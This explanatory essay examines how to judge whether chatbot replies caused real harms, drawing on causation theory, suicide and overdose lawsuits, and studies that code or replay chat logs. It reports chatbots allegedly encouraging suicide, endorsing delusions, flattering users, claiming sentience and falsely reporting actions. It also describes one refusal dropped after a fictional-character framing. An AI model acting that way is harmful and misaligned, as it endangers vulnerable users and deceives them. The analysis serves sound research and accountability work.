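# Establishing whether a chatbot's outputs contributed to a real-world harm

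## What does it mean to say that a chatbot contributed to a harm?

A chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. People use chatbots to do homework and office work, ask medical questions, keep themselves company and talk about their troubles. When a user comes to harm, relatives, doctors, courts and the developer may want to know whether the chatbot's replies contributed to it. They often have the conversation log, which records what the user and the chatbot wrote and can run to thousands of messages. Reading the log is not enough to establish what the user would have done without the chatbot.

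Plaintiffs in the United States now allege several kinds of harm. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that brings such suits, represents the family of a 15-year-old who died by suicide after conversations that, they allege, convinced him that life was suffering. Two more of its clients attribute episodes of psychosis, a loss of contact with reality, to months of manipulation by ChatGPT. Ayanian's *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* describes a case in which the plaintiffs contend that ChatGPT encouraged a man to kill his mother and then himself. CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT* covers a Texas couple's claim that ChatGPT told their son two substances were safe to combine. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports a man's allegation that ChatGPT discouraged him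 from seeking treatment before a blood clot in the lung nearly killed him. All of these accusations include a claim about cause, and Ayanian expects the negligence and wrongful-death suits to depend on it.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot runs on a language model, a very large mathematical function whose numbers the developer has set by training it on text. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. The pick is usually random, weighted by the probabilities, which engineers call sampling. The same message can therefore get a refusal one time and a compliant answer another time, and the reply in a log is one of many the user could have received.

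The model retains nothing between replies, so the software sends it a new block of text each time. This text normally begins with the system prompt, the company's instructions about tone, role and forbidden subjects, which the user does not usually see. It may then include memory, which consists of notes the software has saved from the user's earlier conversations. The conversation so far and the newest message come last. The text has a maximum size, called the context window, and when a conversation outgrows it the software has to drop or condense something, typically the oldest part. A crisis that a user described in the spring may have no influence on a reply in the summer, or it may be included only as a single line of memory.

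Companies also replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* reports that the parents in the overdose case say ChatGPT at first refused their son's questions about drugs, and that they blame later advice from one model, GPT-4o. OpenAI told CBS News that he had used a version that it has since updated and no longer offers to the public. Anyone who asks ChatGPT his questions now will get answers from a different model.

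### Cause as a comparison

Suppose Tom, who is 34 and has lived with depression for years, exchanges 4,000 messages with a chatbot between January and June. They write mostly at night, about his divorce, work and sleep. Near the end, he writes that he has a plan to end his life, and the chatbot replies in message 3,900 that the plan makes sense. Two days later, he dies by suicide. Did the reply contribute to his death?

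The usual way to make such a question exact goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1973 described a cause as "something that makes a difference". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets out his definition, under which an event that happened depends causally on an earlier one if it would not have happened without the earlier one. Philosophers call a statement about what would have happened under different conditions a counterfactual. Nobody can observe what would have happened to Tom without the reply, because he did get it.

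Lewis also held that, when we imagine the change, we should keep the past as it was until just before the event and alter only the event. Tom's illness, his divorce and the 3,899 earlier messages stay the same, message 3,900 differs, and things take their course from there. This rules out arguing that, because a chatbot approves such a plan only when the user is already desperate, Tom must have been in a better state without the approval and so would have lived. That argument is mistaken because it relies on changing Tom's state before the reply, which should stay fixed.

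Even with the past held fixed, there may be no definite fact about what Tom would have done. Lewis allowed for this in 1986 with a wider definition, under which an event is a cause if the effect would have been much less likely without it. His example is a bomb wired to a radiation counter. If we add a dial that sets how many clicks trigger the bomb, and somebody turns it so that an explosion becomes likely and the bomb explodes, then turning the dial was a cause, even though the bomb might have exploded anyway. Suppose that message 3,900 raised Tom's chance of dying that week from 2% to 20%. By this definition, the message was a cause of his death, even though he might have died without it.

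### Compared with what?

"Without the reply" is still vague, since something else would have taken its place. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Suzy steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. The theft made her ill compared with leaving the shop empty-handed, but not compared with paying for the same cake. Some philosophers conclude that a causal claim has the four-part form "this event, rather than that one, caused this outcome, rather than that one". Jonathan Schaffer argues in *Contrastive causation in the law* (2010) that courts already think this way, since they compare the harm with a specific outcome in which the plaintiff was better off.

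Other philosophers disagree and say that the theft was a cause of the illness, but one that a doctor asking why Suzy is ill doesn't need to hear about. An investigator can avoid taking a side by stating the comparison in every causal claim. At least four comparisons are relevant to a chatbot.

| What replaces the actual events | The question about Tom |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | Would he have died in June if he had never used one? |
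| The same chatbot, with a safer reply | Would he have died in June if message 3,900 had urged him to get help? |
| A search engine | Would he have died in June if he had typed the same things into a search box? |
| An earlier intervention by the company | Would he have died in June if staff had noticed his messages in April and acted? |

Different comparisons can give opposite answers. Suppose the chatbot was Tom's only company at three in the morning through the winter, and that it kept him going. He might then have died in February without any chatbot, but he might be alive now if message 3,900 had been different. In that case, the 4,000 messages together prolonged his life, even though one of them shortened it. Lawyers for the family and the company could each truthfully present the comparison that suits their client.

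The comparison with a safer reply fits complaints about how a company built its product, such as the allegation in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* that the chatbot's design led to a daughter's death. But whoever makes the comparison has to specify the safer reply. The chatbot could have refused, given a helpline number, asked who was at home that night or ended the conversation, and Tom might have reacted differently to each. The mother in the overdose case has the last of these in mind. She told CBS News that ChatGPT can end a conversation and that the company removed the programming that did so. The comparison also depends on how far back the change starts. If only message 3,900 is replaced, Tom has still spent five months with a chatbot that may have agreed with him throughout, whereas a more careful chatbot from message 1 onwards might have left him in a completely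 different state of mind.

A search engine is a benchmark for what the person could easily have found without the chatbot. The comparison is most useful when the alleged harm came from a piece of information, such as a false assurance that two drugs are safe to combine. If the first page of search results would have given the same assurance, the chatbot added little. Tom, however, got approval for his plan, which he would not have found in a list of links, though one of them might have led him to a forum where someone would approve of it.

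The last comparison keeps every reply the same and changes what the company did. It is central to the lawsuits over the February 2026 shooting at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Survivors allege that OpenAI knew the chief suspect was planning the attack and decided not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). The plaintiffs also say that the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police; OpenAI denies the claims (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). The provincial government has also sued, and asserts that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the tragedy (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). For that to be true, the police would have had to take the call seriously, have grounds to act, arrive in time and change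 the outcome. Each of these steps needs its own evidence, and the same argument in Tom's case would involve about as many steps.

Omissions raise a further difficulty. Suppose a gardener neglects some flowers and they die. They would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen had watered them, but most people count only the gardener's neglect as a cause, presumably because watering was the gardener's job. Whether a company's silence counts as a cause of a death may likewise depend on what people think the company's job was, so the choice of comparison is not purely a matter of fact. Broadbent (2009) similarly concludes in *Fact and Law in the Causal Inquiry* that what courts count as a factual cause is partly a legal question.

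### But-for causes and contributing causes

A but-for cause is something without which the harm would not have happened. Courts in the English-speaking world mostly begin by looking for one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. A but-for cause need not be the only cause or the largest. Suppose Tom would have lived if any one of three things had been absent: the depression, the divorce or message 3,900. Each is then a but-for cause of his death, so showing that the depression was a cause does not show that the message wasn't.

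A contributing cause is one of several things that together brought about a harm, or made it earlier or worse. The term covers but-for causes and also some causes that fail the but-for test. Suppose that on the same evening a stranger on a forum also urged Tom to go ahead, and that either message would have been enough. Write C = 1 if the chatbot approves the plan, F = 1 if the stranger does, and D = 1 if Tom dies. Then

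D = max(C, F).

Both C and F were 1. If C had been 0, D would still have been 1, so the chatbot's reply fails the but-for test. The stranger's message fails for the same reason, so the test counts neither message as a cause of Tom's death. Philosophers call this overdetermination. (If it had taken both messages to move him, the formula would be D = min(C, F), and each would pass.) One repair, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Christopher Hitchcock, is to test each message with the other absent. When F is set to 0, D depends on C. Courts reach much the same result by holding each wrongdoer liable if their act would have been enough alone. This is difficult to apply in practice because someone has to show that the reply would have been enough without the forum, and no instrument can measure that.

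A chatbot's reply can also change when a harm happens. Suppose that Tom had already fixed on a date in July and would have kept to it, but message 3,900 led him to act in June. He would have died anyway, but the reply took a month of his life, and with it the chance that a friend would notice. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett describes the opposite case, in which rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. Bennett thinks common sense denies that the rain caused the fire but accepts that it caused the delay. By the same reasoning, the reply caused Tom's death to come early. How much that matters depends on how early, since everyone dies eventually and any killing only brings the date forward.

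### People in general and one person in particular

Lawyers distinguish general causation ("smoking causes cancer") from specific causation ("smoking caused her cancer"). Lewis likewise warned against confusing what generally leads to what with what caused what on one occasion. For chatbots, the general question is whether long, approving conversations can bring about suicidal acts at all, and the specific question is whether this one did so in Tom's case. Even if such conversations can bring about suicidal acts, Tom may have died for reasons unconnected with the chatbot. Chatbots could also lower the average risk of suicide across a million users and still have raised it for one of them.

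The general question is also hard to answer because of what statisticians call confounding, in which a third factor raises both chatbot use and the risk of harm. Depression, for example, raises the risk of suicide. It also keeps people awake and alone at night, when they may talk to chatbots more. Heavy users would then die by suicide more often than light users even if the chatbots' replies had no effect on anyone. Heavy use and suicide could also be linked because people turn to chatbots more as their condition worsens.

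Tech Justice Law stresses that the 15-year-old had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. If that is right, it removes the most obvious alternative explanation. But this account comes from the plaintiffs' side, and he could have had a mental illness that no one recorded.

An existing illness can also be part of how a reply causes harm. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that parents allege ChatGPT drew up a schedule for tapering off the medication that was keeping their daughter alive. She would have had no use for the schedule without epilepsy, so on their account the illness and the advice together caused her death. Tom's depression might have killed him whatever the chatbot wrote, and it might also be why message 3,900 influenced him when it would not have influenced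 a healthy man. Under the legal rule that defendants take their victims as they find them, courts do not excuse a defendant because the victim was unusually fragile.

### Cause and fault

Whether a reply contributed to a death is a separate question from whether anyone did wrong. Suppose Tom had asked for the name of a song, the chatbot had given it correctly, and hearing the song again had brought back a loss he could not bear. The reply would have contributed to his death, but nobody would be to blame. Or suppose message 3,900 had arrived after Tom closed the app for the last time. The chatbot would have behaved just as badly, but that message would not have contributed to his death.

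A company can be at fault in that second case, but a claim for the death itself would almost certainly fail. Puppe and Wright (2016) hold that, with one narrow exception, the law never imposes liability where causation is clearly lacking. Other claims do not require a death. As Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the eight US states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 mainly allege that it made unfounded safety claims. A company could make unfounded safety claims even if no reply had ever changed what a user did.

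A chatbot can also contribute to a harm, and the company can do wrong, without the wrongdoing causing the harm, as in the example of Suzy's cake. The parents of the woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence. But a licensed doctor who sent her the same schedule and did nothing more would have put her in the same danger. To connect the company's conduct with her death, the parents need a comparison in which the advice was different, such as one where ChatGPT declined to write a schedule and sent her back to her doctor.

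## What can be learned from reading the conversation log?

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents searched his devices, found the conversations and sued OpenAI that August. The two sides in *Raine v. OpenAI* draw opposite conclusions from the same log.

### Two readings of one log

The *First Amended Complaint* (Edelson, Wade-Scott and colleagues, 2025) contains dated excerpts from Adam's conversations with ChatGPT. His parents' lawyers allege that the excerpts show a homework helper becoming a confidant and then a "suicide coach". In December 2024 Adam wrote that he found it calming to know he could end his life, and ChatGPT replied that many anxious people take solace in imagining an "escape hatch". In March he told it about suicide attempts. After he described a difficult talk with his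 mother, ChatGPT called it "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her for now. Minutes later he wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him, and ChatGPT asked him not to. The day before he died, it offered to help him write a letter to his parents.

The lawyers also count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. OpenAI's moderation software, which scores messages for dangerous content, flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April.

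In its November 2025 response, OpenAI argued that a "full reading of his chat history" shows that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told the chatbot about risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, that went back several years before he first used it. According to Insurance Journal (2025), OpenAI also said in the filing that Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly turned to people he trusted and they had ignored him.

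Most of what the two sides say is compatible. The lawyers acknowledge that ChatGPT gently suggested reaching out for help after several of his most explicit messages, and they quote him as writing that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. OpenAI, in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), objected that the excerpts in the original complaint "require more context", which is different from calling them false. The two sides disagree mainly about how the messages affected him, which neither side's count can settle.

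The lawyers' count of 1,275 mentions of suicide is weak evidence of whether ChatGPT encouraged Adam. It may include replies that urged him to get help, since a message that gives the number of a suicide hotline also mentions suicide. Chatbots also tend to write much longer messages than their users do. Flags have a similar weakness because they measure what a message is about, and they do so imperfectly. The lawyers report that the software gave a self-harm score of 0% to the last image Adam uploaded, which showed his preparations.

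OpenAI's count is also hard to interpret. If ChatGPT told Adam more than 100 times to seek help, then his messages repeatedly looked dangerous enough to prompt that advice, and the family can use the figure to argue that the company should have stepped in. A single reply can also contain both advice to seek help and something harmful.

The count bears on the previous section's comparison with a safer reply. If the family argues that Adam would have lived had ChatGPT urged him to get help, OpenAI can respond that ChatGPT did so repeatedly and he still died. But he received this advice mixed in with everything else ChatGPT told him. In one exchange in the *First Amended Complaint*, ChatGPT resisted a question and gave crisis resources, then answered after Adam wrote that he was building a fictional character. He tried again after that one safer reply, but we don't know what he would have done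 if the following replies had been equally firm.

Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before the first chat, which shows that he was at risk without ChatGPT, but also that he had lived with that risk for years. In the final conversation, ChatGPT referred to 1 August as the date he had set for his death. If he meant it, something brought his death forward by almost four months, and the last night's replies are an obvious possible cause. But the lawyers describe several attempts in March and April, so the date may never have been firm.

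The lawyers also draw a causal conclusion from timing. They allege that OpenAI loosened its rules on conversations about suicide on 12 February 2025, and that Adam's use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, "with a tenfold increase in messages containing self-harm language". The two increases are about the same size, so self-harm may have taken up roughly the same share of his messages throughout. He could have been writing more because ChatGPT engaged more readily, because his condition was worsening, or because a habit was forming. Daily totals would help, since the new rules can't explain growth that began before 12 February.

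### How excerpts mislead

Even an honest selection of quotes from a log of thousands of messages can mislead. Tom's log of 4,000 messages, for example, contains about 2,000 replies from the chatbot. Suppose 20 of them approved of his despair and 100 told him to get help. His family's lawyers could fill a complaint with the 20, while the company could truthfully announce that its chatbot told him to get help 100 times. Neither document would include the other 1,880 replies, about work, sleep and the divorce, although they might explain why he trusted the chatbot.

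In the exchange about the fictional character, the lawyers quote ChatGPT's compliant reply at length but replace the reply before it with a short summary in brackets, so a reader can't judge how firmly ChatGPT resisted. OpenAI publicised a total of ChatGPT's directions to seek help but filed the transcripts under seal, so outsiders couldn't check what it had counted. The family has since chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

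The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* reports a third count, in which the Washington Post found 74 warnings against suicide in account data that the family's lawyers supplied. OpenAI's figure was more than 100 directions to seek help. Both numbers could be right, because "Talk to someone you trust" is a direction to seek help but perhaps not a warning against suicide. The Post also counted 243 mentions of one method by ChatGPT, whereas the lawyers counted 42 discussions of it, and one discussion can contain many mentions. To compare such figures, a reader needs to know whether each is a count of words, messages or conversations, whose messages it includes, and how the counters decided borderline cases.

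### Coding every message

Social scientists deal with selection by writing down rules before applying them to every message, which they call coding. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, did this for 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. ("LLM" stands for large language model.) Some had answered a public survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, which supports people who feel that AI has harmed them emotionally. Their logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o.

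The researchers began by reading samples of the logs and listing recurring behaviours. They reduced 53 candidate codes to 28, each with a definition and examples of what does and does not fit. The codes cover behaviours such as the chatbot endorsing a delusion, the chatbot claiming or implying that it is sentient, and the user expressing suicidal thoughts. Because 391,562 messages were too many to check by hand, the researchers used a Google language model to score how well each code fitted each message, from 0 to 10, given the three messages before it. A code counted as present if it scored at least 7, or at least 9 for some codes, including those about self-harm and violence.

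Then people checked the machine. For each code they took 10 messages that the model had marked and 10 random ones, 560 in all, and three researchers judged each message without seeing the model's answer. The model agreed with the majority on 77.9% of them. That sounds better than it is, because two raters who guess will also agree quite often. Kappa is a measure that corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

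Kappa is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. In this sample, people marked 34% of the messages as "yes" and the model marked 53%. Raters who guessed at those rates would agree on about 49% of messages. The actual agreement was 77.9%, so kappa is (0.779 − 0.489) / (1 − 0.489), or about 0.57 (0.566 in the paper). Agreement among the researchers themselves was only slightly higher, with a kappa of 0.613, so part of the difficulty is that people also disagree about whether a message is a delusion, a metaphor or a game.

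The overall figure hides large differences between codes, and these determine which of the study's results one can rely on.

| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages, averaged over participants | Marked messages that people confirmed in the check |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed or encouraged the user | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| Ascribed grand significance to the user or the conversation | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
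| Endorsed a delusion | 29% | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed or implied sentience | 21% | 13 of 14 |
| Expressed romantic interest | 9% | 11 of 12 |
| Facilitated self-harm | under 0.1% (106 messages) | 3 of 10 |

The figures for affirmation and sentience look solid, but the one for grand significance is probably much too high. If the check is representative, only about 30 of the 106 messages marked as facilitating self-harm did. The sample was only ten, though, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from under 10 to almost 70. Moore and colleagues describe one mistake in which the model marked a mystical passage about resurrecting human bodies as facilitating self-harm.

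Two of the researchers checked two of the most sensitive codes by hand. They read every user message that the model had marked as suicidal or violent, and kept 69 of the 81 suicidal messages and 82 of the 133 violent ones. After the suicidal messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%, though this share depends on the weak code in the last row of the table. The paper gives contradictory figures for how often the chatbot encouraged or facilitated violence, a third of cases in one passage and 17% in another.

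The model can also miss relevant messages. People marked 25 messages in the randomly drawn half of the sample, and the model missed 6 of them. Such misses hardly affect an average over hundreds of thousands of messages, but in an inquiry into one death, a missed message might be the decisive evidence. Moore and colleagues recommend their tool only for broad statistics or as a filter before people read the messages. An inquiry into a single case would use it as a filter, but somebody should also read a good number of the messages it did not flag, especially those from the last days before the death.

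### Do affectionate messages keep people talking?

The study's most suggestive findings are about messages that affirm a relationship between user and chatbot. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative position. After the chatbot claimed sentience, it was more than 50% longer. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became 7.4 times as likely to do so within the next three messages. Many plaintiffs believe that chatbots draw people in with affection, and these findings seem consistent with that.

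These findings fit the opposite explanation just as well. Moore and colleagues compared messages at the same relative position in their conversations. If two messages are both halfway through, and one is followed by twice as many messages, its conversation is twice as long in total. The comparison can therefore show that romantic messages turn up in long conversations, but not that they make conversations long. People who are lonely or already infatuated may both talk for longer and write more romantically. The researchers allow for this in their summary, where they write that such topics could "promote or result from" heavy use, but in their conclusion they write that relational themes "promoted extremely long conversations".

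To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to find conversations that were similar until the chatbot replied affectionately in some and neutrally in others, and then compare what followed. Even then, the chatbot may have been affectionate because of something the user had just written, and only randomly assigning the chatbot's replies would rule that out.

### What the logs leave out

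The study has no comparison group. We know that the chatbots affirmed these 19 people in about 65% of messages, but not how often chatbots affirm people who come to no harm. If that rate is also 65%, it cannot explain why these people were harmed and others were not. If it is 20%, affirmation becomes a plausible cause, though these users may have elicited more of it. The researchers left out logs without signs of delusion, so we can't use their data to make this comparison. They also warn that many of the behaviors they coded occur in ordinary conversations.

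The 19 people are also not a random sample. They volunteered, and most already believed that a chatbot had hurt them. One person supplied 121,415 messages, nearly a third of the total. Only three people wrote more than four suicidal messages each, so the figures on how chatbots respond to suicidal users are based on very few people.

The logs also leave out much of what happened to these people. The researchers had no medical records or official diagnoses, and only four participants gave their age or sex. A log doesn't show whether someone had stopped sleeping or taking medication, or what a friend said on the phone, unless the user mentioned it. The user's messages are also one person's account, sometimes written in distress. Adam Raine's statement that people had ignored his cries for help is evidence of how he felt, and weaker evidence of what those people had noticed or done.

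Even the conversation itself may be incomplete. ChatGPT exports each conversation as a branching tree, because a new branch starts whenever a user edits an old message or asks for a new reply. Moore and colleagues had to pick one branch and drop the rest. They also dropped messages that the app hides from users, although these can influence the replies. These omissions are reasonable in a statistical study, but in a single case the abandoned branches could be revealing. They might show, for example, that a man asked for a new reply five times before the chatbot agreed with him, which would make his part in what followed different from that of a man who got agreement at the first attempt.

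### Reading in order

The order of the messages is the best clue to causation that a log contains, and counts don't capture it. An investigator can note whether the user or the chatbot first raised an idea, which of them made it bigger or more concrete, and whether the user's messages changed after particular replies. In the Raine excerpts, Adam brought up suicide first. The lawyers allege that ChatGPT later added practical detail he had not asked for. If that is right, the chatbot escalated an idea that he had introduced, at least on that occasion.

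Reading the whole log added to what was known about the case of Allan Brooks. Brooks, a 47-year-old father in Toronto with no psychiatric history, had been discussing thought experiments with ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. The delusion lasted about three weeks in May 2025. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for nearly four years, obtained the full transcript, which *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* describes as longer than all seven Harry Potter books combined. According to Fortune (2025), his October 2025 analysis revealed facts that earlier accounts had missed, including false statements that ChatGPT had repeatedly made to Brooks. Adler has also called on technology companies to disclose more, but he cautions against relying on their own analyses because they will be "more inclined to publish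 materials that reflect positively upon the company" (quoted by Santa Clara University).

An outside reader has to be careful too. Wilkins reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* that Adler began to doubt his own expertise as he read. When a chatbot writes that it has done something, the log proves only that it made the claim. Someone who knows the system must check whether the chatbot did it, or could have.

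Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues note that Brooks kept asking in the transcript whether his discovery was real, at one point writing "You're not just hyping me up, right", and that ChatGPT reassured him more than fifty times. A count of flattering messages would miss this pattern. Brooks was wavering when he asked, so he was at least open to a different answer, whereas a user who never doubts might have gone on believing whatever the chatbot replied. For an investigator, replies to expressed doubt are therefore better evidence of influence than unsolicited praise. The repeated questions could also mean that Brooks already wanted a yes and would have kept asking until he got one, which would make ChatGPT's replies less incriminating.

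Brooks eventually got a different answer from another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which helped him give up his belief, Fortune reports. This is weak evidence that he would have been spared the three weeks if ChatGPT had disagreed with him early on. Although the case resembles a natural experiment, in that he took the same belief to two chatbots and gave it up after the second, he may already have been looking for a reason to stop believing it when he consulted Gemini. The ChatGPT log alone might not even show why he stopped.

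### Measuring who influences whom

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, turned the idea of order into a statistical model and applied it to logs from 19 people gathered in largely the same way. A language model had labelled each of 390,447 messages according to whether it endorsed a delusion. Users did so in 15.3% of their messages and chatbots in 28.6% of theirs. The researchers then asked whether earlier delusional messages help to predict later ones. For a user's next message, the model is roughly

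log-odds of a delusion = a + b₁ × (lingering influence of the chatbot's delusional messages) + b₂ × (lingering influence of the user's own).

The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and a, b₁ and b₂ are numbers the researchers estimated from the data. Each delusional message raises the matching influence, and the increase then fades at a constant rate per turn. When several such messages come in quick succession, the increases add up. A similar equation predicts the chatbot's next message. Together, the two equations give four pathways, and for each the researchers estimated how strong a message's effect is and how quickly it fades.

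| Pathway | Turns until half the push has faded | Average increase in the odds of a delusional message |
|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 0.46 | 1.3 times |
| Chatbot to user | 0.81 | 1.5 times |
| User to the user's own later messages | 2.40 | 1.5 times |
| Chatbot to its own later messages | 2.52 | 3 times |

A user's delusional message has a strong but short-lived effect on the chatbot, with a coefficient of 5.68, compared with 1.25 for the chatbot's effect on the user. After about two turns, the chatbot's effect on the user is the stronger of the two. When the researchers removed the pathway from chatbot to user, the model fitted the data worse by far more than chance could explain. They conclude that the evidence favours a loop in which user and chatbot influence each other, over the view that chatbots merely echo their users.

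This kind of evidence is called Granger causality, after the economist Clive Granger. One series of events "Granger-causes" a second if the two histories together predict the second better than its own history does alone. Mehta and colleagues stress that this doesn't prove causation. For example, a user might believe that someone is watching him but only hint at it, in a message that the labelling model marks as harmless. The chatbot picks up the hint and spells out the belief, so the model labels its reply "delusional". Five minutes later the user states the belief outright. In the data, the chatbot's delusional message comes before the user's, although he held the belief all along and might have stated it anyway.

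Such cases are plausible because the labelling model missed about a fifth of the user messages that people judged delusional, and the statistical model treats every label as correct. When a label is wrong, the chatbot's reply can provide some of the missing information about the user's state of mind, so it would help to predict the user's next message even if it had no effect on him. The labelling model is also given the three messages before the one it labels, so a delusional reply from the chatbot could make it more likely to label the user's next message delusional. Both problems could inflate the estimated influence of chatbots on users, and it is unknown how much of that influence would remain with better labels.

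The analysis also does not show whether firmly contradicting the user would have helped. It compares what tends to follow when a chatbot endorses a delusion with what tends to follow when it does not, and a reply that does not endorse one may change the subject, ask a question or contradict the user. The estimates also describe 19 people who had severe delusional episodes, so they are at best a starting point for assessing someone else whose log is before a court.

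The largest effect in the table is the chatbot's influence on its own later messages, and this effect also has the clearest mechanism. The model's input includes the earlier conversation, so a delusional reply in the morning can shape replies that afternoon. An investigator who reads only the final exchange may therefore blame the wrong message. In Tom's log, the approval in message 3,900 might stem from something the chatbot wrote weeks before, if that text was still in the model's input. An investigator can test this without putting anyone at risk by changing the earlier reply and running the conversation again.

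## What does it show to run the conversation again?

If the developer still has the model that wrote the logged replies, an investigator can give it the conversation up to some point, record its new reply, and then do the same with a different model. This procedure, called counterfactual replay, can show how likely a harmful reply was, whether another model would have avoided it, and which earlier messages made it more likely. It can't show what the user would have done after a different reply.

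### One reply at a time

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed conversations of 18 people who reported psychological harm, taken from the same collection of logs as the coding study in the previous section. They cut the logs into overlapping stretches of up to 20 messages and kept 589 of those in which the original chatbot had clearly shown one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm.

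Suppose one of these stretches came from Tom's log and ran from message 3,881 to 3,900, with ten messages from Tom and ten replies. The model under test first gets message 3,881 alone and answers it. It then gets messages 3,881 to 3,883 and answers again. Message 3,882 is the reply Tom actually received. This continues until the model has answered message 3,899. The researchers score its answers but never put them into the conversation, so each of the ten answers shows what this model would have written if it had taken over from the old model at that moment.

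Another model, GPT-5.1, labels the answers by the same method as in the coding study. The result for behaviour a is

S(a) = Σₕ Σᵤ s(a, h, u) / Σₕ U(h)

Here h runs over the stretches chosen for that behaviour, u runs over the user's messages in stretch h, and U(h) is the number of those messages. s is 1 if the answer gets the label and 0 if it doesn't, so S is the share of answers that show the behaviour. GPT-5.1 agreed only moderately with human readers on these behaviours (a kappa of about 0.51), so small differences between models mean little.

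| Who wrote the replies | Endorsed a delusion | Facilitated self-harm | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 7.0% | 28.0% |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 62.3% | 7.0% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 36.7% | 3.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 32.1% | 0.0% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | 18.5% | 1.0% | 16.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 12.3% | 0.0% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (Alibaba) | 9.0% | 0.0% | 5.7% |
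| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 1.2% | 0.0% | 70.0% |

The models responded very differently to the same messages, and no single ranking from worst to best fits them. The small model Qwen3.5-9B, for example, rarely endorsed a delusion but almost never discouraged self-harm.

For a lawsuit about a death in 2025, the row for GPT-4 Turbo may matter more than the one for GPT-5.4, which did not exist at the time. GPT-4 Turbo came out before GPT-4o and endorsed delusions half as often, so a family could argue that OpenAI already had a model that would have given safer replies. But GPT-4 Turbo also discouraged self-harm only about half as often as GPT-4o, so OpenAI could answer that keeping it would have exposed users to a different danger.

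### Why did GPT-4o do better the second time?

Moore and colleagues put endorsing delusions in one category with three related behaviours, including claims of sentience. The original chatbots showed these behaviours in 86.2% of replies. When GPT-4o answered the same messages again, it showed them in 50.3%. Yet GPT-4o had written at least 64% of the original replies, and the model is unknown for another 26%. Why did it show these behaviours so much less often the second time?

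One reason could be how the researchers chose the stretches. Suppose GPT-4o endorsed delusions in half of its replies, at random, whatever the user wrote. Of every 1,000 stretches with ten replies, about 55 would contain eight or more endorsements by chance. If the researchers kept only those 55, the endorsement rate in the original replies would be 82%. If they then ran the model on those stretches again, the rate would fall to 50%, even though the model had not changed.

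The example comes close to the real figures, but in it, stretches of conversation differ only by luck. In real logs, some conversations are delusional from beginning to end, and a model that answers those messages again will keep endorsing the delusion, so luck probably explains only part of the gap.

The rerun also differed from the original conversations. It lacked everything the user had written before the stretch began, and any system prompt or memory that OpenAI's product may have added. It used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, but OpenAI changed the model repeatedly under the same name. OpenAI withdrew one 2025 version because it was so sycophantic, as Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) note in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*.

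The figures for discouraging harm offer a rough check. The researchers chose those stretches because the original chatbot had discouraged harm in them, so luck should make the originals look better than the rerun. The rate did fall for violence, from 19.1% to 7.2%. For self-harm, it rose slightly, from 28.0% to 30.0%, which suggests that something other than luck changed too. But this evidence is weak, because the self-harm stretches came from only six people and the violence stretches from four.

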